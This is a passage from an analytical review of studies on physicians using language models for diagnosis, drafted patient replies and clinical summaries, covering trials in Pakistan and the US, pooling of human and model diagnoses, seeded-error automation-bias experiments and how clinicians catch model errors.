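The physicians in Pakistan had trained in using language models before the trial. The trial's entry in another registry, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), lists at least 10 hours of training on using ChatGPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating the answers. LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the work, reports 20 hours, including practice in recognising when the model is wrong. Both the trial's abstract and the university present the result as a case for training.

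This trial can't show whether training improved the physicians' results, because everyone, including the control group, took the training before the researchers assigned them to groups. It therefore measures the effect of access to GPT-4o on physicians who already know how to use it. Measuring the effect of training would have required a comparison with untrained physicians who had the same access. The training explanation also fits poorly with the management trial, whose participants got only basic instructions and technical help yet scored about as well as GPT-4.

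A lower starting point probably explains part of the difference. Without the model, physicians in Pakistan scored 43%, against 74% in the US trial, so they had much more room to improve. With the model, they scored close to what the US physicians did with ordinary resources. This comparison is only suggestive, because the cases may have differed in difficulty and the graders in strictness. The trial in Pakistan also used a newer model, GPT-4o rather than GPT-4, though GPT-4o scored no higher there than GPT-4 did in the US.

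Poor prompting is a plausible explanation for the result of the US diagnosis trial, because a physician who types a short question leaves out most of the case. It explains less of the shortfall in Pakistan, where trained physicians scored 11.5 points lower than the model. Some of them must have received good answers and not used them fully. But according to LUMS, physicians outperformed GPT-4o in 31% of cases, so copying all of its answers would have worsened the results in those cases. The lead researcher, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, said that they involved warning signs and contextual factors that the model seemed to have missed. A team that used the physicians' answers in those cases and GPT-4o's in the rest would have scored higher than either alone.

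### Combining answers without a conversation

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tried to get that benefit by calculation. They used 2,133 vignettes from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians practise on cases, and 40,762 sets of diagnoses that physicians had already entered. They asked five models to rank their five most likely diagnoses for each case. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B, all now several generations old.

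Physicians and models describe the same disease in different words, so software first matched every answer to a code in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical terms. Each diagnosis scored 1 if it was first on a list, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The researchers multiplied this score by a weight assigned to the physician or model that made the list. Each model had its own weight, but the physicians shared one because many of them had solved only a few cases. The researchers set the weights using one fifth of the cases and tested them on the other four fifths.

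Suppose one physician's list starts with sarcoidosis, another's with lymphoma and a model's with a fungal infection, and all three put tuberculosis second. With equal weights, tuberculosis scores 1.5 and each of the three first choices scores 1, so the group's top diagnosis is one that nobody had put first.

Combining one physician's list with a model's was more accurate than using the model's alone for all five models, even though four of them were more accurate than the average physician. Adding a model's list to those of one physician or a group also improved accuracy, and the two best models improved it more than another physician would have. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually improved accuracy slightly.

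Combining physicians' and models' diagnoses works because they make different errors. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its five suggestions in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those. Wrong answers are also spread over a huge number of possible diseases, so two wrong answers seldom match, while correct answers reinforce each other.

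However, the models' and physicians' errors were not independent. The published percentages imply that the model with the fewest misses and an individual physician both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with about 17% if their errors had been independent. That is 1.4 times the independent rate, above the limit of 1.2 that Amoei and colleagues suggest for adopting a tool. Combining the answers still improved accuracy, which is a reason not to use that limit to judge whether a team can improve accuracy.

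This calculation uses fixed weights to combine answers that the physician and the model gave separately, so the physician can't abandon a correct diagnosis because of the model's advice or ignore a model that deserves more weight. In the trials by Goh and colleagues, by contrast, physicians had to judge in each case how far to trust GPT-4, often on the cases they found hardest. Zöller and colleagues show how much useful information the separate answers contain, but they did not test whether physicians who saw the combined list would make better final decisions. They name automation bias and aversion to algorithms among the possible obstacles.

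*Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for independent pooling more generally. One of its datasets uses an AI that reads images, not a language model. Twenty-one endoscopists diagnosed 504 growths from colonoscopy videos without the AI's diagnosis, then diagnosed the same growths with it at least two weeks later. Researchers can therefore pool the unaided diagnoses with the AI's and compare the result directly with what the same endoscopists decided after seeing its advice.

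Pooling requires someone to record an independent diagnosis in every case and software to match it to the model's answer. Zöller and colleagues suggest a less demanding arrangement in which a second physician gives an opinion only when the first disagrees with the models or is unsure. They also expect smaller gains in practice than on their vignettes, because the platform's editors may choose cases for their teaching value and the physicians' first choices were wrong more often than would be expected from error rates in ordinary clinics.

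### What the pooled studies add

Across ten studies, Wang and colleagues' estimate for diagnostic accuracy was imprecise, but they found a clearer benefit on composite scores, which combine several aspects of diagnosis or management. Clinicians with a model scored 4.88 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 9.12), but only two of the ten studies contributed to that figure. These are almost certainly the two US trials by Goh and colleagues, because combining their results with the standard formula reproduces both the estimate and its interval. The figure would then be an average of results already described, so it would not independently confirm them.

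Wang and colleagues also give a prediction interval for this gain, from −31.65 to 41.42. This is the range in which the effect in a new, similar study would probably fall, whereas a confidence interval expresses uncertainty about the average effect. A prediction interval therefore has to allow for differences between hospitals, tasks and models. Two studies provide very little information about the size of those differences, so the formula extends the interval 12.7 standard errors to either side. With many studies, it would extend about two standard errors, and the same figures would give a range from about −1 to 11.

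The prediction interval shows that the two trials are too few to predict what would happen at a third site. For example, the trial in Pakistan found a gain of 27.5 points, which is far outside the confidence interval but well inside the prediction interval. The prediction interval should not lead a hospital to expect that its physicians might lose 30 points by using a model.

Pooled results from three studies show no time saving. Clinicians using a model took 0.4 minutes longer, with an interval from about four minutes faster to five minutes slower. In the studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using it did not consistently outperform it.

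*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) drew on more evidence, from 15 studies with 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations. Assistance improved accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29). Goh and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of about 16 points when planning their diagnosis trial, so this would be a gain of roughly three points on their scale. Their null result is compatible with a gain that small, because a trial of 50 physicians designed to detect eight points could easily miss it. The 0.20 figure is probably the best single estimate of the average benefit for the models of that period.

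### Evidence from 2026

Most of the striking results published in 2026 come from testing models without a physician. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, did better than physicians on several kinds of diagnostic task, including real emergency department cases. CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems* reports that o1 was right 78% of the time on published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A stronger model can give better advice, but the Pakistan trial shows that physicians may not use all of it. These results also don't show how many of o1's errors a physician would catch.

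*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) examines how physicians respond to a model's suggestions. Specialists made a diagnosis, saw the suggestion of a model-based system and could then change their minds. The study reports the share of wrong first diagnoses they corrected and the share of right ones they abandoned for a wrong one. These are close to g and b, the two probabilities that team accuracy depends on, except that the first share is calculated over all the physicians' errors, including those where the system was also wrong. Physicians occasionally gave up a correct diagnosis. The system helped them correct the most errors in diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000, where unaided physicians did worst.

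A smaller study had a similar result to the management trial. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, published in March 2026, practitioners averaged 28.97 points on five cases by themselves and 33.62 with a model, while the model alone averaged 33.80. The improvement is 16%, but the paper reports it as 116.1%, which is the assisted score as a percentage of the unassisted one. With the model's help, practitioners matched its average score but did not exceed it. Their scores varied more than the model's, so some of them may well have beaten it.

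### What a vignette leaves out

In all of these trials, the physicians started from findings someone else had gathered. Goh and colleagues give this as a reason not to take GPT-4's 92% score as support for letting it diagnose unsupervised.

tportal's *Umjetna inteligencija se loše 'igra doktora'*, a Croatian news report, describes a study in which 1,300 people in the UK played patients and consulted ChatGPT or another chatbot about their assigned symptoms. Only about a third arrived at the right diagnosis, no better than people using an ordinary internet search. The researchers said people may describe symptoms imprecisely or leave out something essential. Physicians would do this less often, but they also choose what to tell the model and can leave out facts it needs.

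Some newer simulations include part of this work. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports one in which Microsoft's system MAI-DxO had to choose which tests to order. It was more accurate than generalist physicians and chose tests with lower estimated costs. Real care also continues after the first decision, and a single written case contains little of what a physician has to take into account. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* lists these considerations, including the patient's preferences, the limits of the local health system and how the disease changes between visits.

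The trials also put physicians under little time pressure. Physicians in the US diagnosis trial typically spent almost nine minutes on a case. In the management trial, using GPT-4 added two minutes per case, which would add 40 minutes to a clinic of 20 patients. A physician short of time might consult the model less or read its answer less carefully.

Finally, mistakes in a vignette have no consequences. The management trial did not deduct points for harmful suggestions, and the US diagnosis trial did not deduct them for wrong diagnoses on the list, so accepting bad advice could lower a score only if it displaced a better answer. In a clinic, every extra diagnosis on the list may lead to another blood test or scan, with its own costs and risks. Research on patients could measure these, but *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found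 that most measured short-term performance on a task rather than outcomes for patients or the health system.

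## Experiments that give physicians wrong advice

The trials of GPT-4 and GPT-4o left the models' own errors in place, which made it hard to measure how a wrong recommendation affects a physician. A model tends to err in difficult cases, which a physician might have got wrong anyway. Researchers can avoid this problem by seeding errors, giving some physicians correct advice and others wrong advice about the same case.

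### Three wrong recommendations out of six

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the Pakistan trial of GPT-4o, and colleagues ran such an experiment between June and August 2025 with 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using language models. The study appeared first as a preprint titled *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, then in *NEJM AI* in 2026.

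Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case, conventional resources, or both. The researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations for 22 randomly chosen physicians and left all six unmodified for the other 22. The cases came in random order so that nobody could spot a pattern. According to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, the researchers wanted subtle, clinically significant errors that a trained doctor should be able to identify.

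Physicians who got only correct advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who got some wrong advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Top-choice accuracy, which counts only the diagnosis a physician considers most likely, was 90.5% in the first group and 76.1% in the second. The grading allowed half marks for a reasonable alternative, but the standard deviations in the preprint imply that physicians almost never got them, so the top-choice percentages are close to the share of cases each group diagnosed correctly.

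The overall score here depends much more on the final diagnosis than the score in the US diagnosis trial, where the final diagnosis earned only about a tenth of the points. The researchers at first planned scoring similar to the US trial's, according to AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025). The registration that MedPath copied gives 18 points for the most accurate final diagnosis and a point or less for each other item, so the final diagnosis is worth roughly 60% of the total. With this scoring, a physician could gain little by writing at length, and most of the gap between the groups comes from wrong final diagnoses.

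The 14-point average understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the recommendations in the affected group were correct. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with correct recommendations, the whole loss came from the three cases with wrong ones, where it would be 28 points. For the top diagnosis, the raw figures imply a fall of 29 points on those cases, from about 90% to about 62%, and the adjusted figures imply a fall of 37 points. The loss on those cases would be smaller if physicians who noticed an error then distrusted correct advice too. Scores for individual cases would settle this, and they would be more useful than the average for estimating how often physicians catch a mistake.

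About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If wrong advice had no effect on the rest, the 29-point fall becomes about 41 points among those who consulted it. This estimate is rough because a physician might have read the recommendation for one case and skipped it for the next.

As in the earlier Pakistan trial, all the physicians were trained, so the effect of the training is unknown, but they still missed many errors. In a follow-up with ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, warning signals beside the advice raised trained physicians' scores by 7.6 points.

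A 2026 preprint found a larger effect in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain and nerve conditions. *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, by Hudes, reports that 225 physicians made harmful choices in 49.4% of the decisions targeted by deliberately harmful advice, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two of them detected the manipulation. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and advice designed to cause harm is a poor guide to a model's ordinary mistakes.

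### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

In a reply to the trial by Qazi and colleagues, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that bad information from a colleague also misleads physicians. A doctor who takes over a patient may accept the previous doctor's wrong diagnosis, which would not be called automation bias.

The trial can't resolve this objection because no physicians received the same wrong advice from a human source. That comparison was needed to separate deference to machines from the effect of wrong information.

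The lack of a group working without advice is a bigger problem. The trial compares wrong advice with correct advice, so physicians given wrong advice may have abandoned a correct diagnosis, but they also went without help that the other group received. If physicians working alone would have diagnosed 62% of the flawed cases correctly, those who ignored every wrong recommendation would have stayed at 62%, while correct advice would have raised the other group to about 90%. The trial would then have produced the same result without the advice misleading anyone. If physicians working alone would have been right in 85% of those cases, the wrong advice would have lowered accuracy by 23 points, and correct advice would have raised it by only five or six.

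The truth probably lies between these. The researchers chose errors that a trained doctor should be able to identify, which suggests that many of the physicians could have managed without the model. But physicians without a model scored only 42.6% in the earlier Pakistan trial, although that trial's cases may have been harder and its rubric gave less weight to the final diagnosis.

How a physician should respond to a model's advice depends on which of them is right. If both are right, the physician loses only the time spent reading the advice. If only the model is right, the physician needs to change their answer, and if only the physician is right, they need to keep it. If both are wrong, the physician needs help from elsewhere, such as another test or a specialist. Qazi and colleagues controlled whether the model was right, but the physicians could read its advice from the start, so nobody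 can tell what they would have answered without it. The result therefore can't be used to estimate b, the chance that a clinician who was right takes wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

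Experience therefore helped most when the suggestion was wrong. This fits either explanation, because experts depend less on help and have more reason to reject bad advice. The ten correct suggestions at the start may not have mattered much. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* cites research in which physicians accepted correct diagnostic suggestions more readily than they rejected incorrect ones, regardless of their order.

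A study of Danish primary care shows how researchers could test the objection directly. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 physicians to make decisions about written cases of urinary tract infection before and after receiving a diagnostic signal. The signal was equally accurate for everyone, but it was presented to some as an AI prediction and to others as the result of a dipstick test, which they commonly use. A seeded-error trial with a similar design would attribute the same wrong diagnosis to a model for some physicians and to a colleague for others. Physicians would first answer without advice, so the trial would also show how many correct diagnoses each source led them to abandon.

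The objection matters for choosing a remedy. If physicians defer to software in particular, teaching them how the software fails may help. If any confident wrong answer misleads them, it may be better to have them commit to a diagnosis before they hear someone else's. Whatever the cause, a hospital that relies on physicians to catch a model's errors has the same problem.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

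A physician who reads one wrong recommendation may be unable to tell that it is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians a way to tell and tested whether they used it. Their two experiments included 223 physicians recruited through an online survey platform. The AI was fictitious, and it only sorted patients into two groups rather than writing text.

The physicians imagined treating an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with an unproven drug. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

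The classification was meaningless, because both groups responded identically. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50, the difference between the two. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| Experiment | AI's label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
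| Effective drug | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of patients labelled "high" would recover, compared with 48% of those labelled "low". The label alone accounts for this difference, because physicians withheld the drug more often from patients labelled "low", though it would have worked equally well for both groups.

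The ratings barely changed between the two experiments, even though the drug's real effect fell from 50 to 0. The recovery rate among treated patients stayed at 70%, which is close to both ratings for the "high" group. Many physicians may have judged the drug by how often treated patients got better, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway. This would be more understandable in the first experiment, where a typical physician left only about three patients in the "high" group untreated and so had few to compare against. In the second, a typical physician left about 19 of the 30 "low" patients untreated, saw most of them recover, and still rated the drug at 47.

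The physicians made that error even for patients who, according to the AI, would benefit little, so it is not automation bias. The AI's influence is the gap of about 20 points between the two labels, and even that may not depend on the labels coming from a machine. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in members of the public in 2025. They explicitly described the classification as AI-based only in the later study of physicians, which also differed in other ways. This gives some support to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, although neither study compared an AI label directly with a human one.

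In the first experiment, physicians' opinions of AI didn't predict who would follow it. Neither their general attitudes nor their rating of this AI's reliability had a significant effect on how often they gave the drug. Clinicians' stated trust in a tool may therefore be a poor predictor of whether they will check it.

The results also suggest that feedback alone will not make clinicians good reviewers. These physicians learned the outcome of every decision immediately, which is much more feedback than clinicians get when they sign discharge summaries. But they saw only the outcomes of their own choices, which the labels had influenced.

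Vinas and colleagues suggest, more charitably, that the physicians were sensibly deferring to a system when they had no knowledge of their own. Doctors learn to follow protocols unless they have a strong reason not to, and nobody had told them whether this system was experimental or validated. With a real disease, they would also have had the patient's history and their own experience to weigh against the label. This reading explains why they started by following the AI, but it doesn't explain as well why they rated the drug differently for the two groups after 60 outcomes. Chance would have made the drug look better in the "high" group for some physicians and in the "low" group for others, so it can't account for a consistent gap across more than 200 people.

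### What a planted error leaves open

Experimenters decide how many errors to plant, so their results show how errors affect physicians but not how often real models make them. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, half the recommendations in one group were wrong. If wrong advice lowers scores by 28 points and a model gives it in 5% of similar cases, the average loss compared with perfect advice is 1.4 points. Physicians might catch fewer errors when errors are that rare, but even if every error led them to a wrong diagnosis, top-choice accuracy would fall by less than five points.

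The experiments therefore give no reason to think physicians would do better without a model. In the earlier Pakistan trial, physicians with access to GPT-4o scored far higher than those without it, despite the model's mistakes. The results from deliberately inserted errors matter most for tasks where a model is often wrong or where a single mistake can cause serious harm.

Experiments may also plant the wrong kind of error. PPC Land reports on a Stanford study in which language models made severe clinical errors in as many as 22% of cases. Failures to recommend a critical test or treatment accounted for 76.6% of the severely harmful errors. Because omissions are harder to notice, experiments that plant only false statements may overestimate how many of a model's harmful errors physicians would catch.

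The choice of cases also makes planted errors easier to catch than real ones. A researcher can put an error into a case that most physicians would solve unaided, but a model's own errors are probably more common in cases that physicians also find difficult.

A researcher can also make an error more convincing than a model would. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students make diagnostic decisions with an algorithm's help. Explanations improved their decisions when the algorithm was right and worsened them when it was wrong. The drop in performance measured in a seeded-error trial therefore depends partly on how persuasively the researchers argue for the wrong answer.

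In practice, the physician can also contribute to the error. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions*, found that models' advice changes with what the clinician tells them. If a physician mentions a mistaken suspicion, the model may appear to confirm it. Experiments that use prewritten recommendations can't reproduce this effect, because every physician in a group reads the same text.

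Evidence from real consultations is reassuring but limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which a classifier could not reliably tell whether the physician who wrote a note had help from a chatbot called PreA. The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians were not directly adopting the model's content. The notes could also look alike because PreA mostly suggested what the physicians would have written anyway. The comparison did not single out consultations in which PreA was wrong, so it doesn't show how physicians handled bad suggestions.

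## Experiments with errors in drafted messages and summaries

Physicians who ask a model about a diagnosis often already have an answer in mind, but those who review a drafted reply to a patient may not, because they read the draft instead of working out what to say. Whether they notice a mistake then depends on how closely they read and what they compare the draft with.

### Four wrong replies out of eighteen

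In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. The physicians received 18 portal messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply, and four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers then checked whether the physicians had edited out the errors before "sending" the replies.

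For each of the four errors, epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with it adequately. The average physician missed about two thirds of the errors. One physician caught all four and may have been unusually careful, but luck could also explain it. If every physician had an independent one in three chance of catching each error, there would be a 22% chance that at least one of the 20 would catch all four.

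Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each erroneous draft unchanged. In total, 13 to 15 left the error in, so four to eight must have edited the draft but missed the error. A hospital that counts edits to measure how carefully clinicians review drafts would record those cases as successful checks.

Ninety per cent of the participants called the drafts trustworthy, and they may have done so because they missed most of the errors. A physician who noticed only 1.3 of the four errors would have seen mistakes in about 7% of the drafts, when the true figure was 22%. Missed errors make a tool look more reliable, which gives people a reason to check it less.

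Medical Economics describes the missed errors as critical mistakes with serious implications for safety. The study is small and had no comparison group of physicians writing their own replies, so it doesn't show how many mistakes the physicians would have made unaided. Some may also have noticed an error but judged it tolerable. The drafts' error rate of 22% is also high. In visual search, people miss more targets when targets are rare. If the same is true of errors in drafts, physicians might catch a smaller share of them in a real inbox.

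### How far clinicians depart from the draft

The 7% figure for unsafe drafts, used earlier to calculate errors sent, comes from a previous study in *The Lancet Digital Health* (Chen, Bitterman and colleagues, 2024). In the study, GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. Physicians edited these drafts and also wrote their own replies. The edited replies were closer in content to GPT-4's drafts than the physicians' own replies were.

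One possible explanation for this similarity is that the drafts contained useful advice that busy physicians wouldn't have had time to type. Bitterman told TechTarget that the technology could reduce the burden on clinicians while educating patients better. But the researchers said that clinicians are needed to add instructions for the patient. A draft can explain a symptom clearly but omit the instruction to come in that day, and a physician who edits only the existing text may not add it. Comparing texts can't show whether physicians kept the model's content because they agreed with it or because it was already there.

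Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, went further by asking doctors about their editing. Nine ophthalmologists at Sankara Eye Hospital in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in June and July 2025. They wrote some answers from scratch and edited GPT-4o's drafts for others. In a third condition, they could change the draft only by telling GPT-4o how to revise it. Three doctors answered each question, one in each condition, producing 432 answers. The doctors then rated answers from colleagues in other groups without knowing which method had produced them.

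| | Writing from scratch | Editing the draft | Instructing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Drafts changed | – | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Average length of answer | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Editing drafts directly saved an average of 24 seconds per answer, but the saving came from the drafts that doctors left unchanged. When they changed a draft, they took about as long as when they wrote the answer themselves. Judging by the averages, they spent about 21 seconds on each draft they didn't change, which is enough time to read about 60 words once. That may be enough for a general question about cataract surgery, but it would not be enough to open a chart and check a patient's latest blood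 test.

*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital in early 2025, also found no reliable time saving. Seventeen physicians completed discharge summaries and referrals for six simulated patients. Those who edited a model's drafts finished summaries about a minute faster than those who wrote their own, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower. Those who edited drafts took longer than the others to finish the referrals.

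The ophthalmologists found instructing the model the easiest method, mentally and physically, and writing from scratch the hardest. But instructing was the slowest method when a draft needed changes. The doctors gave 134 instructions to revise 51 answers, and two answers needed as many as seven. One doctor complained that every draft made several points and that no single instruction could fix them all. The doctor also had to check whether each revision had worked. Instructing occasionally introduced technical errors and ambiguities. Direct editing avoided these but took more effort. But the raters considered the answers revised by instruction the least harmful, so the new errors were probably rare or minor, unless the raters missed them too.

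Some of the drafts were plainly wrong. GPT-4o answered no when asked whether cataract surgery involves a needle in the eye, and one doctor changed the answer to yes. Another draft advised going without food for six hours before surgery, but a doctor pointed out that two hours are enough under the usual local anaesthetic. An ophthalmologist can catch both errors from general knowledge, without a patient record.

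Other disagreements never led to an edit. One draft told patients to wait a week before washing their hair. A doctor who would have said two weeks left it alone because it was "not completely wrong". Doctors said they often did this, and one worried that the drafts were changing how doctors think. Sharma and colleagues call this automation bias, although this doctor had noticed the difference and decided to let it stand. Hospitals may even welcome more uniform advice. Another participant remarked that surgeons give different dates for the first follow-up visit, while a hospital would want them all to give the same one.

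Doctors who started from drafts also produced answers that raters scored higher for accuracy and completeness than answers written from scratch. Raters judged the answers written from scratch harmful twice as often as edited drafts, though the counts are small. Doctors typing from scratch averaged only about 15 words, and such a short answer can omit a necessary warning. One example of a harmful answer told a patient that complete bed rest was not recommended and that they could resume daily activities. Replies that clinicians write without a draft are therefore often flawed too. But doctors left 110 of the 144 drafts in the direct editing condition unchanged, so the good ratings mostly reflect GPT-4o's writing. The ratings are weak evidence of how well the doctors checked the drafts, and nobody can calculate a detection rate without a list of the errors in the original drafts.

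Editing can also remove content that belongs in a document. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, summarises a Korean study in which six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases by hand, then edited a model's drafts for the same cases after an hour's break. On a five-point scale, raters gave the edited notes 4.23 for completeness, the handwritten notes 4.03 and the unedited drafts 4.34. Editing therefore lost about a third of the drafts' advantage over the handwritten notes. Some of the cuts may have been sensible, since the ophthalmologists also deleted more than they added, mostly to spare patients long answers. The Korean physicians already knew the cases from writing their own notes, which should have made them better reviewers than someone new to the case.

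### Errors that look as though they belong

A trial in a paediatric emergency department measured detection rates for errors that a model made by itself. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes the results, which the researchers posted as a preprint in October 2026. The researchers randomised 153 children who were going home into two groups. Staff assembled the discharge documents for one group from standard templates, while an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) running on the hospital's own computers drafted them for the other. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had drafts from the model.

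Clinicians removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of its 22 wrong expansions of abbreviations (27%). If each error is treated as an independent test, the 95% confidence intervals are about 60% to 95% for the additions and 11% to 50% for the abbreviations. The true uncertainty may be greater because one clinician may have reviewed several drafts, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

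Clinicians missed many of the wrong expansions even though these errors were common, with 44 in 58 drafts. This may be because a wrong expansion replaces something that was really in the notes. "RA", for example, can mean room air or rheumatoid arthritis, and a reader who expects something at that point in the sentence may accept either phrase, especially if both are common medical terms. An addition may be easier to catch because it is an extra claim, and a clinician who has just seen the child may realise that nobody mentioned it.

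Yesil presents the trial as evidence that human oversight misses errors, which is fair for abbreviations. Oversight worked much better against the additions, and reviewers found no serious discrepancy in any of the 117 final records. However, the model drafted only 58 of those records, so the true rate of serious discrepancies in model-drafted records could still be as high as about 5%. Families understood the documents equally well in both groups. The trial did not follow the children's health after discharge.

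Clinicians had edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but as in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, editing a draft did not guarantee that they found its errors. To learn what reviewers miss, a hospital has to compare both the original draft and the signed version with the record, as the researchers did here.

The difference between the two kinds of error also complicates comparisons between models. Reviewers caught 24 of the 44 errors overall, or 55%. Suppose a newer model stopped adding unsupported claims but still misread abbreviations just as often. The detection rate would fall to 27%, even though the clinicians were just as careful and missed 16 errors instead of 20.

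Some false statements are even harder to spot because they fit the patient's history. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* gives an example from simulated primary care records. A model's summary said that a patient's diabetes medication was increased because control was worsening. The dose had gone up, but according to the record this was because the patient had tolerated the starting dose of metformin. The repeat blood test had not yet been done. The clinician who spotted the error had gone back to the full record. Knowledge of diabetes would not have revealed the error, because worsening control is a good reason to increase the dose.

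Finding omissions also requires comparing the summary with its source. In *CARE* (2026), a study of checking software, three clinicians working without the software found 50.4% of the important omissions in model-written summaries. They had the source text, were asked to mark what was missing, and had co-authored the study, so they probably found more than a clinician would at the end of a shift.

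| Error | Who was checking | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in drafted portal replies | 20 primary care physicians | 25–35% for each error |
| Unsupported additions to discharge documents | Emergency department clinicians | 82% |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviations | Emergency department clinicians | 27% |
| Omissions from summaries | Three clinicians told to look for them | 50% |

The rates come from different tasks, so they can only be ranked roughly. The most useful comparison is within the emergency department, where clinicians reviewed the same drafts for both kinds of error.

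How much these rates matter depends on which errors a model makes. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found omissions in 47% of GPT-4's summaries, hallucinations in 42% and inaccurate versions of real information in 10%. Only a third of the summaries had none of these errors. Most of the errors were minor, with an average score for potential harm of 0.57 out of 7, and only three in the study were rated as potentially causing permanent harm. GPT-4 is now an old model, so a hospital would need to measure the error rates of the model it uses.

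### What happens to an error after someone signs it

The false diabetes diagnosis in the London patient's record led to an invitation for eye screening before anyone corrected it. According to rationals, in *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It’s Wrong?*, the error came to light because he had already booked a routine blood test for the day after the letter arrived. The nurse questioned the entry and went through the notes with him, whereas a language model summarising the same record could not have asked him about it.

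Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, simulated that situation. They studied what they call diagnostic overcall, in which a model writes down a possible diagnosis that the record doesn't support. This error is subtler than the one in the London summary. For example, a clinician might mention a recurrence of cancer only because the patient keeps asking about it, and note that it is unlikely. A model might then list recurrence among the diagnoses under consideration.

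The researchers used records from MIMIC-III, a research database of hospital admissions from before language models wrote clinical notes. For each admission, they picked a diagnosis that was absent from the record. The language model Qwen3.8-27B reworded one passage of a note without changing its meaning, to make a control version. The same model then added the diagnosis to that passage as a possibility that nobody had ruled out. Another model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, read each version of the record and wrote the hospital-course section of the discharge summary. The researchers counted the error as having spread if the added diagnosis appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in the summary of the control.

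The added diagnosis spread in 24.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 16.8 to 32.4) when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% (10.9 to 22.2) when it was one that rarely does. The difference could be chance. The rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2% among the five other models that the researchers tested as readers. The summaries almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility and hardly ever stated it as confirmed.

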